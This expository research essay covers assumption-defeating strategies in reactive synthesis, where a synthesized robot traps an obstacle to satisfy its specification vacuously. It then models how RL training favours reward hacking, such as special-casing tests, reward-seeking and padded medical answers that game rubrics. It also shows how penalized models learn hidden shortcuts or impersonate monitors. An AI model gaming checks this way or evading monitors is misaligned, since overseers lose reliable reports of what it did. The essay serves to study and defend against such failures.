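Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a program from a formal specification of how it should respond to its environment, which is everything outside the program. The developer specifies what the system should do, and the tool determines how to do it (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019, *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*). The tool solves a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs, looking for a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever the environment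 does.

Often no system can meet a specification in every environment until someone adds assumptions about the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes a hardware specification in which every request must eventually receive a grant, but no grant may directly follow a cancel signal. This is impossible if the environment cancels at every step. Assuming that cancel signals never come makes the specification achievable, but the resulting system would ignore them.

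In that example, the assumption may turn out false without the system causing it. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in which the system makes the assumption false. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only route between the rows is through the middle column. The robot starts in the lower right corner and must keep returning forever to both that corner and the upper left one. The obstacle starts in the lower left corner. In each round, the obstacle moves by at most one cell, then the robot sees where it went and also moves by at most one cell. Neither can enter an occupied cell.

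An obstacle that parked in the middle column would make the robot's task impossible. The specification therefore includes the assumption that the obstacle is itself a robot that keeps returning to the lower left and upper right corners. Under that assumption, a sensible strategy is for the robot to wait until the obstacle has gone up, enter the lower middle cell, wait there until the obstacle reaches the upper right corner, and then go up and left to its own goal. It returns in the same way.

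Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to a synthesis tool called slugs, which produced a different strategy:

1. If the obstacle enters the middle column, the robot waits for it to continue to the upper row. The robot then goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever, so the obstacle can never return to that corner.
2. If the obstacle stays where it is at the start, the robot goes to the lower middle cell and stays there forever. The obstacle is now shut in and can never reach the upper right corner.

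Either way, the assumption is false and the robot never visits the upper left corner. The strategy is still correct because the specification requires the robot to make its rounds only if the obstacle makes its own.

### Ranking the ways to pass

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this behaviour to that of a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

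They trace the problem to how the formula scores the four possible outcomes. The table compares the plain conditional with two of the alternatives they discuss. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters, not their size.

| Outcome | Plain "if A, then G" | Error-resilient scoring | Cooperative scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds, G holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A fails, G holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
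| A fails, G fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A holds, G fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The blocked maze belongs in the third row. The plain conditional scores it as highly as full success, but the cooperative scoring ranks it below an outright failure by the robot.

Bloem and colleagues list four requirements for a good system. It should be correct, fulfilling its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. It should not be lazy when they fail. For example, if an air traffic controller's specification assumes fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, a system built from the plain conditional may stop serving all planes when one too many arrives, although it could have ignored the extra plane or responded a little more slowly. The system should also never give up. If it cannot guarantee success against the worst possible environment, it should still try, because the real one may be less hostile. Finally, it should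 cooperate by allowing or helping the environment to meet the assumptions.

The plain conditional achieves only one of the four goals, correctness. Bloem and colleagues reviewed ten other approaches and found none that achieves all four. They also doubt that a perfect solution exists, because the right treatment may depend on the application.

### Repairing GR(1) synthesis

Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic, the usual language for such specifications, can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Practical tools therefore often use a restricted class called GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, define it by formulas of this form:

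(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so GF p means that p keeps happening forever. The p's are assumptions and the q's are guarantees. Solving a game with N states takes on the order of mnN² steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once. That was fast enough to synthesize the arbiter of an industrial data bus, the circuit that decides which component may use the bus.

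By De Morgan's laws, the left side of the formula fails if any one of the p's stops recurring. A GR(1) specification therefore has m + 1 branches, one in which the system does its job and one for each assumption it might defeat. In the maze, m is 2, and slugs used both unwanted branches, one for each opening move by the obstacle. Engineers add assumptions to make a specification achievable, but each assumption the system can influence also gives it another way to satisfy the specification without doing its job.

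A stricter reading of the conditional, common in GR(1) tools, rules out some of these branches. Bloem and colleagues' 2014 paper has an example in which the environment should keep making requests but may not repeat one before it receives a grant. A system that never grants anything makes these two assumptions incompatible, so it passes under the ordinary reading. The stricter reading rejects this system if a grant is required at the next step, because the system violates its guarantee before the environment violates an assumption. But it still accepts the system if a grant is only required eventually, because there is no moment at which the system has violated that guarantee.

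Another remedy is to allow only assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the system does. A tool can check this by swapping the roles of the two players and solving the game again. Chatterjee and colleagues impose this condition on the assumptions that their algorithm generates. The assumption in the maze example is reasonable, but it would fail the check because the robot can block the obstacle. Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong.

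Majumdar and colleagues keep such assumptions and restrict the strategy instead. They require it to be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite sequence of moves, the environment must still be able to meet its assumptions. The slugs strategy violates this once the robot has settled in the lower left corner.

No GR(1) formula can express the new requirement, because it isn't a property of single runs. If the obstacle never reaches the upper right corner in some run, the robot may have trapped it, or the obstacle may have been free to go there and didn't. The two cases differ only in the moves that were available but not taken, so the algorithm itself has to change.

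The usual algorithm builds a set of winning positions in repeated passes. It accepts a position if the system can force progress towards a guarantee or keep the game away from the positions that an assumption requires. The new algorithm accepts a position of the second kind only if some path from it still leads to the guarantee. Where the guarantees could be met without the assumptions, it also adds those assumptions to the list of guarantees. This doesn't change the meaning of the original conditional, because "not A, or G" is equivalent to "not A, or both A and G".

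In the worst case, the number of steps in the new algorithm still grows with the square of the number of states. In practice, it was about ten times slower than the usual algorithm on the maze problems and produced much larger controllers. For a maze with 20 rows, the usual algorithm took 21 seconds and returned a controller with 64 states, while the new one took 201 seconds and returned one with 5,799. But the usual algorithm's controllers blocked the obstacle in every maze tested, so they were no use for getting the robot to do its rounds.

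The method relies on the environment being able to use whatever path the system leaves open. If the obstacle had to return to the lower left corner to recharge its battery before going to the upper right, even the sensible strategy would block it, because the robot is then waiting in the lower middle cell. Non-conflictingness also doesn't prevent laziness, since the system may still do anything when the environment breaks an assumption by itself.

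### Detecting vacuous passes

Vacuous satisfaction was already a concern in model checking, where a program tests whether every possible run of a finished design satisfies a formula. The standard example is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* notes that a system satisfies this vacuously if nobody ever sends a request. In 1997, Beer and colleagues introduced an automatic test for such cases that covered a limited class of formulas, and *Vacuity detection* later extended it to a much wider class.

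The test replaces part of the formula and checks whether the verdict changes. If "a grant" is replaced with "something impossible", the formula holds only if there are no requests. A design that still passes therefore makes no requests, and it satisfied the original formula without needing any grants. If the design now fails, the failing run contains a request, and the designer can inspect that run to see a request followed by a grant. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness.

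*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) reduces the test to two checks, one with the chosen part replaced by "true" and one with it replaced by "false". If the verdicts agree, the part made no difference, provided the formula is monotone in that part, meaning that making the part true more often can only help the formula hold, or can only hurt it. Otherwise, the verdicts can agree even though the part matters. For example, "Whenever the light is on, it is on at the next step" passes under both replacements, but whether a real design satisfies it depends entirely on when the light is on.

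The test would catch the slugs strategy. Replacing the robot's guarantee with "false" reduces the specification to the condition that the obstacle does not keep visiting its corners, and every run of the strategy meets that condition. But a controller needs only one interesting witness to pass. Suppose another controller cooperates if the obstacle first moves into the middle column, but shuts the obstacle in forever if the obstacle stays put. Some runs meet both the assumption and the guarantee, so this controller passes. Non-conflictingness would reject it, because that property requires an open path after every sequence of moves, not just at the start.

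Vacuity checks can also raise false alarms. For example, a rule about backup power passes vacuously on a model of a machine with no backup, but nothing is wrong. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman observe that users find many vacuity results highly informative but dismiss others as meaningless.

The same idea can guide synthesis. Kress-Gazit and Torfah discuss an arbiter that must eventually grant every request from two processes, but never both at once. A tool may return a design that ignores the requests and grants access to each process in turn. Researchers also call this design vacuous, even though requests do occur, because it would satisfy the stronger rule that grants continue with or without requests. To produce a non-vacuous design, the tool must satisfy the specification while ensuring that each strengthened version of it fails on at least one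 run. For the arbiter, that could be a run in which a process stops making requests and then stops receiving grants. In the maze, it would mean at least one run in which the robot and the obstacle both complete their rounds, so the controller that cooperates after only one opening move could still meet this requirement.

### Selection without a motive

The slugs strategy fits only part of the argument about optimizers and weak branches. Like any disjunctive requirement, the specification guarantees no more than its weakest branch, and a blocked maze is about as little as a designer could get. The prediction that an optimizer will deliver that minimum rests on four premises. Three of them hold here, since slugs chooses the branch, its only criterion is whether the specification is satisfied, and the branches differ in value. The fourth fails because slugs doesn't compare the branches by the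 effort they take, so it can't prefer the easiest one.

The usual algorithm probably blocked the obstacle in every maze because of how it searches, since indifference alone would not explain such a consistent result. It ranks positions by the pass in which it accepted them, then moves towards lower ranks. Majumdar and colleagues show that a position from which the system can reach its goal may have the same rank as one from which it can only defeat an assumption. When the ranks are equal, the choice between the positions depends on details of the program that have nothing to do with what the designer wants.

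A preference for small controllers could easily supply the missing penalty on non-blocking solutions. Engineers like small controllers because they are easier to understand, and bounded synthesis looks for the smallest one by raising a limit on the number of states until a solution appears. In the original maze, this preference would make little difference, because the blocking controller has 10 states and a simplified variant of the new algorithm, which can miss solutions, found a non-blocking one with 12. With 20 rows, however, the smallest non-blocking controller that Majumdar and colleagues report has 5,732 states, while the blocking one has 64. Favoring small controllers would then favor blocking, and all four premises would hold.

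The team behind the release rule offered sign-off as an acceptable alternative to testing, but nobody offered the robot the option of trapping its neighbour. That option arose because the designer wrote "we expect A" as "if A", which is harmless only while the optimizer can't control A. Making the weak branch more demanding might be a sensible way to repair sign-off, but it would make no sense for the maze, because the designer doesn't want the robot to trap its neighbour more thoroughly.

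## How training selects among ways of earning reward

The synthesis tool in the maze never compared the branches by effort, so nothing made it favor the easiest one. Training an AI model doesn't compare branches by effort either, but it does respond to how often each one earns reward, which is enough to produce a steady preference.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a checker gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training program then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make well-rewarded attempts more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. When the rewards are "verifiable", the checker is usually a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on code. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's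 average. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

### From pass rates to habits

Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. It can follow a demanding strategy and write a program that solves the problem in general, or follow a weak one by guessing the test inputs and writing a program that returns the right outputs only for those inputs. Either strategy can earn the full reward.

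Let x be the share of attempts that use the weak strategy, and let r_weak and r_demanding be each strategy's chance of earning the reward. The average reward is then r̄ = x·r_weak + (1 − x)·r_demanding. Replicator dynamics, a model that biologists use for competing types in a population, makes each share grow in proportion to its advantage over the average:

dx/dt = x(r_weak − r̄)

d(1 − x)/dt = (1 − x)(r_demanding − r̄)

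Dividing each equation by its own share gives the growth rate of that share's logarithm. Subtracting the second result from the first cancels r̄:

d/dt ln[x/(1 − x)] = r_weak − r_demanding

The left side is the rate of change of the log-odds of the weak strategy over the demanding one. It depends only on the difference between the two pass rates.

If the weak strategy passes 80% of the time and the demanding one 30%, the log-odds rise by 0.5 per unit of time. A weak strategy that starts at 5% of attempts has log-odds of ln(5/95), or −2.94, so it reaches parity after 2.94/0.5, or about 5.9 time units. (The learning rate determines how many training steps make up one unit.)

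| Time | Share of attempts using the demanding strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.33 |
| 5.9 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 11.8 | 5% | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.0006% | 0.80 |

The average reward more than doubles, although neither strategy has improved. An engineer who watches only the reward would think the model was getting better at programming.

Real training methods follow this pattern only roughly. A plain gradient method that keeps one adjustable score per strategy changes the log-odds at the rate 2x(1 − x)(r_weak − r_demanding). The log-odds move in the same direction, but slowly while either strategy is rare. In the example, the weak strategy would need about 25 time units to become as common as the demanding one.

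A more general equation covers any property of a model's answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for a "trait" with a score s, such as 1 for a program that special-cases the tests and 0 for one that doesn't. Let ω be the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

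ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance is positive if the step raised the probability of answers that have the trait. The second term matters only for traits whose score can change while the answer stays the same, such as a pattern in the model's internal activity. A program either special-cases the tests or doesn't, so the second term is zero here. If a step multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + η(R − r̄), where R is the answer's reward and η is a small step size, the covariance is η·x(1 − x)(r_weak − r_demanding), which is the replicator equation again.

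Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Copying the suggestion was therefore a second way to earn reward, and the researchers set its pass rate to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% in different runs. Each question had four options, so copying did worse than random guessing in the 10% run. The researchers then measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer, and the sum of their step-by-step Price estimates closely matched the measured change in this rate.

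The match is less predictive than it may seem, because ω comes from the model after each step. The Price equation accounts exactly for a change in behaviour, but predicting which strategy will spread still requires estimating the pass rates.

### Reliability and effort

Effort does not appear in any of these equations. The cost model for people and firms assumed that an optimizer takes the branch with the lowest cost, but training favours the branch that most reliably earns reward. Suppose a general solution takes 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of written reasoning, a special-cased program takes 200, and both pass 80% of the time. Training then leaves the log-odds between them unchanged. If the general solution passed more often, training would favour it despite the extra reasoning.

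Effort affects which strategy training favors only when it changes the reward. If the designers deduct 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, the general solution in this example earns 0.60 on average and the weak one earns 0.78, so training shifts toward the weak one. If they cut off every answer at 1,500 tokens, the general solution never finishes and earns nothing. Longer solutions also have more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a solution with 20 steps is correct 67% of the time, compared with 96% for one with two steps.

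Training may well favour longer answers when nothing penalizes them. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) relates the early change in answer length to properties of the model before reinforcement learning, using a formula similar to one in quantitative genetics that describes how a population responds to selection. Standard training pushed towards longer answers, but changing the prompt and the length budget reversed the trend. A designer therefore can't make a general assumption about whether training will reduce the model's effort.

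Pass rates also change as the model practices. Suppose the demanding strategy's pass rate starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 per time unit, while the weak strategy's stays at 0.8. The gap closes after 10 units, when the weak strategy makes up only 39% of attempts, and its share then falls. If the demanding strategy improves half as fast, the weak one makes up half of attempts after 7.2 units. The demanding strategy then gets only half the practice, so it would probably improve even more slowly. The weak strategy can therefore become dominant even if the demanding one would eventually have been more reliable.

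### Strategies that training never samples

A strategy that the model never tries earns no reward, so training cannot reinforce it. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait became more common if it tended to accompany good answers and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones, even though the reward rule ignored the trait. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not become more common or rarer.

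Each training run on the small language model contained 12,800 answers (100 updates, each with 16 questions and eight answers per question). If the model used some weak strategy once in 100,000 attempts, such a run would have only a 12% chance of containing it. A run of a million answers would almost certainly contain it, and training could then amplify it. A strategy's absence from a small trial run is therefore only weak evidence that it won't appear in a large one.

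The demanding strategy can become just as rare. In the table, it accounts for about six attempts in a million after 30 time units. If engineers then repaired the tests so that special-casing always failed, training would have almost nothing to reinforce, because a further 12,800 answers would have only about a 7% chance of including an attempt at a general solution. If they had made the same repair after 11.8 units, when the demanding strategy still made up 5% of attempts, it would have returned to parity with special-casing after another 9.8 units.

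Chance can also remove a strategy. If two strategies pass equally often, the equation predicts no change in their shares on average, but each update rests on a limited sample, in which one strategy will do better by luck. If each round's shares are those found in a random sample of the previous round's successes, one strategy eventually fills the whole sample and the other disappears. Because the expected share stays constant, a strategy that starts at 30% has a 30% chance of surviving. A weak strategy can therefore take over without any advantage in reward.

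Plain gradient methods can favor a strategy because it is already common. Suppose a model uses strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that A and B always pass while C always fails. Under replicator dynamics, A and B both grow as C shrinks, and A stays twice as common as B. A plain gradient step changes each strategy's score by its share times its advantage over the average reward. A's score therefore rises by 0.06 and B's by 0.03, so A becomes more than twice as common as B. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists such "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the ways a model's starting point shapes the outcome of training.

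### Loss of solution diversity

Researchers often detect this narrowing by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), earlier studies found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem. If it picks a method at random for each answer, pass@1 is 50% and pass@8 is 99.6%. If it always uses A, pass@1 rises to 60%, but pass@8 falls to 60%.

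Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that the narrowing can eventually destroy accuracy too. They treat two answers as sharing a strategy if, in training, reinforcing one also reinforces the other and updates on other answers affect both in much the same way. On a set of mathematics problems, the groups this definition produced largely matched solution methods a person would recognize.

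A theorem by Huang and colleagues states that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of answers, GRPO and two related methods come to place nearly all the probability for a given problem on one strategy. This result holds with high probability, so they expect an occasional run to escape it. A second theorem states that a model needs some minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate on varied problems, so accuracy must fall once training leaves too few. In experiments with models from the Qwen and Phi families and five training recipes, accuracy fell abruptly after a period of apparent success.

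Two of the five recipes included a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, which limits selection but doesn't stop it. If designers subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the log-odds of the weak strategy settle at their starting value plus (r_weak − r_demanding)/β. In the coding example, this is −2.94 + 0.5/β. The weak strategy stays in the minority only if β is greater than 0.17, and at β = 0.05 it accounts for 99.9% of attempts. Huang and colleagues prove, for this penalty and a related one, that the best policy comes arbitrarily close to using a single strategy if the gap in reward is large enough compared with β.

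Their remedy is to deliberately preserve several strategies during training. A separate language model writes short descriptions of different methods for each problem, the trained model attempts the problem under each description, and an added term in the training objective prevents any method from outpacing the others. This raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points on the Qwen models and 11.5 on the Phi models. This remedy suits problems where every listed method is legitimate. In the coding example, it would preserve special-casing along with the general solution.

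### Alternatives that the training data do not separate

Sometimes the two ways of earning reward lead to the same behavior throughout training. This happens when two features both predict the right answer in every training example, or when two goals call for the same action in every training level. Both ways then earn the same reward, so which one the model learns depends on other differences between them, such as which is faster to learn.

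Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, set up such a tie with images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a network could classify the images using either half. When the researchers shuffled the digits across images after training, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the photographs instead hardly changed accuracy. The networks had learned the digit, which is much simpler than the vehicle, and ignored the vehicle.

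A well-known example from reinforcement learning is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles well but often ran past it to the end of the level, because they had learned "go right" instead of "get the coin". This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

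These experiments don't show that training always selects the simplest alternative. Langosco and colleagues found that the mistake became much less common when the coin's position was random in even a small share of the training levels, since "go right" then succeeded less often than "get the coin". In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues (2024) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it, for instance by changing how much of the image the feature covers. Networks often relied on the more easily extracted feature even when it was less predictive. How easy an alternative is to learn therefore depends on the network and the data, and a language model pretrained on much of the internet starts with learned behaviors that the networks in these older experiments lacked.

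### Varied training and the search for reward

The CoinRun result suggests varying the training until every unwanted strategy fails somewhere. This works against strategies that depend on a particular setting, but it may favor an unwanted strategy that works in every setting.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They want to replace the mostly qualitative arguments on the subject with quantities that researchers can compare and test, and they checked the framework on several models and training set-ups. One trait of concern is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and then does that. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking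 more likely.

A run of 1,000 attempts shows why this might happen. If all the attempts take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be practiced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be practiced at most ten times, while a skill that transfers perfectly between environments can still be practiced 1,000 times.

In the post's toy model of this idea, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a skill specific to the environment. Either approach can eventually reach perfect performance, and the model being trained improves at each in proportion to how often it uses it. The habit of reasoning about reward and the skills both transfer between environments to some degree, but progress at one approach doesn't improve the other.

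In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a higher pass rate than the local skill and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if both start with the same pass rate and reward-seeking improves much faster. Adding environments makes learning more effective for whatever transfers between them. If reward-seeking is more skilled on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills, enough environments make it dominant even when it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is close to a straight line when initial frequency and number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

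The post calls several of these assumptions unrealistic, particularly that the two approaches never help each other. A reader's comment objects that the model ignores how hard a skill is to acquire. One general skill may be easier to acquire than many local ones, which would favour reward-seeking further. But if reward-seeking still needs the local skill in each environment, acquiring both may not be worthwhile.

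A reward-seeking model doesn't have to discover the weak branch of each disjunctive requirement separately. Special-casing tests is only one trick, but a model that works out what the checker will accept has learned to look for the easiest branch of any requirement, including ones it didn't see in training.

The evidence that training produces such models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of one training run, that their grader favored one thing and some other authority, such as their users, favored another. Later versions acted more in line with the grader's preference. The pseudonymous blogger vigji did not find this effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), which applied the same test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before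 and after reinforcement learning. This suggests that growth in reward-seeking depends on how developers run the training, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the original result.

### Penalties that a model can avoid in two ways

Developers often use a monitor, such as another language model, to flag shortcuts, and they deduct reward for the ones it flags. The model being trained can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking ones that the monitor misses.

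According to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), models trained against such monitors can learn to cheat too subtly for the monitor to catch, or to trick it by impersonating it. A monitor that works well at the start of training may therefore miss much of the cheating later.

Differences in pass rates can explain which strategy training favours. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1. Honest work passes 30% of the time, and both open and hidden shortcuts pass 80% of the time unless a monitor catches them, in which case they earn nothing. If the monitor catches 90% of open shortcuts and 10% of hidden ones, honest work earns 0.30 on average, open shortcuts 0.08 and hidden shortcuts 0.72. Honest work earns more than open shortcuts, but training will favour hidden shortcuts over both. For honest work to earn the most, the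 monitor would have to catch more than 62.5% of hidden shortcuts, or the designers would have to raise honest work's pass rate above 72%.

Hu and colleagues try to avoid this competition between strategies. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, their method lets the model learn from it but confines the resulting changes to a separate set of parameters, which engineers remove after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, removing these parameters could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

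## Rubrics and written policies that models can satisfy cheaply

Developers use rubric-based reinforcement learning for open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is sound the way tests can check code. A language model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the training program converts the verdicts into a reward. Answers can receive the same reward by meeting many different sets of criteria, and some of these sets leave out the most important part of the answer.

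### From verdicts to a reward

Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let sᵢ be 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The usual reward is the weighted sum divided by the highest possible total:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sum in the denominator includes only positive weights, since a negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early account of the method, recommends weighting factual correctness more heavily than style. But *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a weighted sum assumes each criterion contributes independently. An answer that misses a criterion with a weight of 3 can make up the lost points by meeting three criteria with a weight of 1 each.

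GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so that average acts as a moving pass mark. If the average answer meets 12 of 20 equally weighted criteria, GRPO reinforces any answer that meets 13, regardless of which seven it misses.

### Where the alternatives come from

A criterion can contain an explicit "or", as in "tells the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department", but grading instructions can also create alternatives. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge's instructions allow an answer to meet a criterion containing "such as" without including every listed example. Their example is a criterion about the side effects of iron supplements, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". An answer that mentions only cramps passes, although cramps are not on the list. The set of branches is therefore open-ended,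 though in this case any of them seems to convey the point.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on criteria with an explicit "or" and recorded which branch it came to prefer. The evidence on rubrics is therefore indirect and concerns two other ways that alternatives arise. In compensation, scores are summed, so points on easy criteria can make up for failing a hard one. In partial acceptance, the judge passes an answer that meets only part of a compound criterion.

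Rubric writers are commonly advised to split criteria that contain "and", which reduces partial acceptance but makes compensation easier. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) recommends splitting most such criteria. For example, a criterion that requires an answer to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms becomes two criteria. The judge can no longer overlook half of the requirement, but the model can now earn half of the credit by meeting only one criterion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that splitting criteria too literally makes the reward less reliable, and that partial credit can go to answers that are confidently wrong. Its rubric writers aim instead for the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

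### Higher scores and worse medical answers

The most direct experiment on compensation is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open language models, on medical questions with rubrics of about 20 to 30 criteria. They repeated each training run with three random seeds and measured two things:

- **Coverage** is the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, under detailed criteria specific to each conversation. These resemble the criteria used in training.
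- **Appropriateness** is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote and which the researchers kept out of training. They ask whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B training, with the model saved at regular intervals, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps.

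The trained 4B model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times the length of the untrained model's. The trained model's answer to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, one judge chose the untrained model's answers 66% of the time and the other 94%.

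The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Both effects were smaller than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing the answer. An answer that dropped the most important recommendation and named one more item would therefore score about six points higher.

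A rubric can give as much reward for a reminder to drink water as for a correct decision about how urgent a case is. Training favours whatever earns reward most reliably, and a small model can write such reminders without clinical reasoning, so it learns to write more of them.

### Tests of other explanations

The researchers then varied the training of the 4B model to find out what was responsible. The table shows the main results.

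| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
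| Same criteria in bundles | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test alone doesn't rule out length as a cause. The bundled version is better evidence against this, because its answers were much longer than those under the halved limit and still scored almost eight points higher.

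Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help either. The KL penalty for moving away from the original model restored most of the appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning, so that coverage rose by 1.8 points instead of 5.5.

The choice of judge doesn't explain the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that produced these scores, was not used to give the training rewards. When GPT-5.6-luna scored the same answers, it gave lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order. No physicians graded these answers, but on a separate set that physicians had graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

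The data were not the cause either. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised appropriateness to 66.3 with answers from the same medical collection and its companion sets.

Changing how the verdicts combined did help. In the bundled version, the researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five bundles and told the judge to credit a bundle only if all its criteria held. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points without changing the wording of any criterion.

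### How bundling changes the incentive

Suppose the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other criteria, and the weights wᵢ are all positive and add up to W. Under the weighted sum, the expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / W. Increasing pᵢ raises the expected reward at the rate wᵢ/W, however good the rest of the answer is.

Now put the criterion in a bundle b with total weight W_b. The bundle earns its weight only when every criterion in it holds, which happens with probability P_b, the product of their separate probabilities. The bundle therefore contributes (W_b/W)·P_b to the expected reward, and the rate becomes

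∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (W_b/W) · P_b/pᵢ

Since pᵢ is in the denominator, the criterion that the model meets least often has the highest rate in its bundle. Take a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, four of them in one bundle. The model meets three of the four 90% of the time and the fourth, the crucial decision, 20% of the time. When the criteria are scored as a sum, all four have a rate of 0.1. Bundling raises the rate for the crucial decision to 0.29 and lowers the rate for each of the others to 0.06.

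The drawback is that an incomplete bundle gets no reward. When the researchers put all the criteria in one bundle, about two-thirds of the answer groups that GRPO compared had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Appropriateness still reached 36.9, but coverage was only 33.5.

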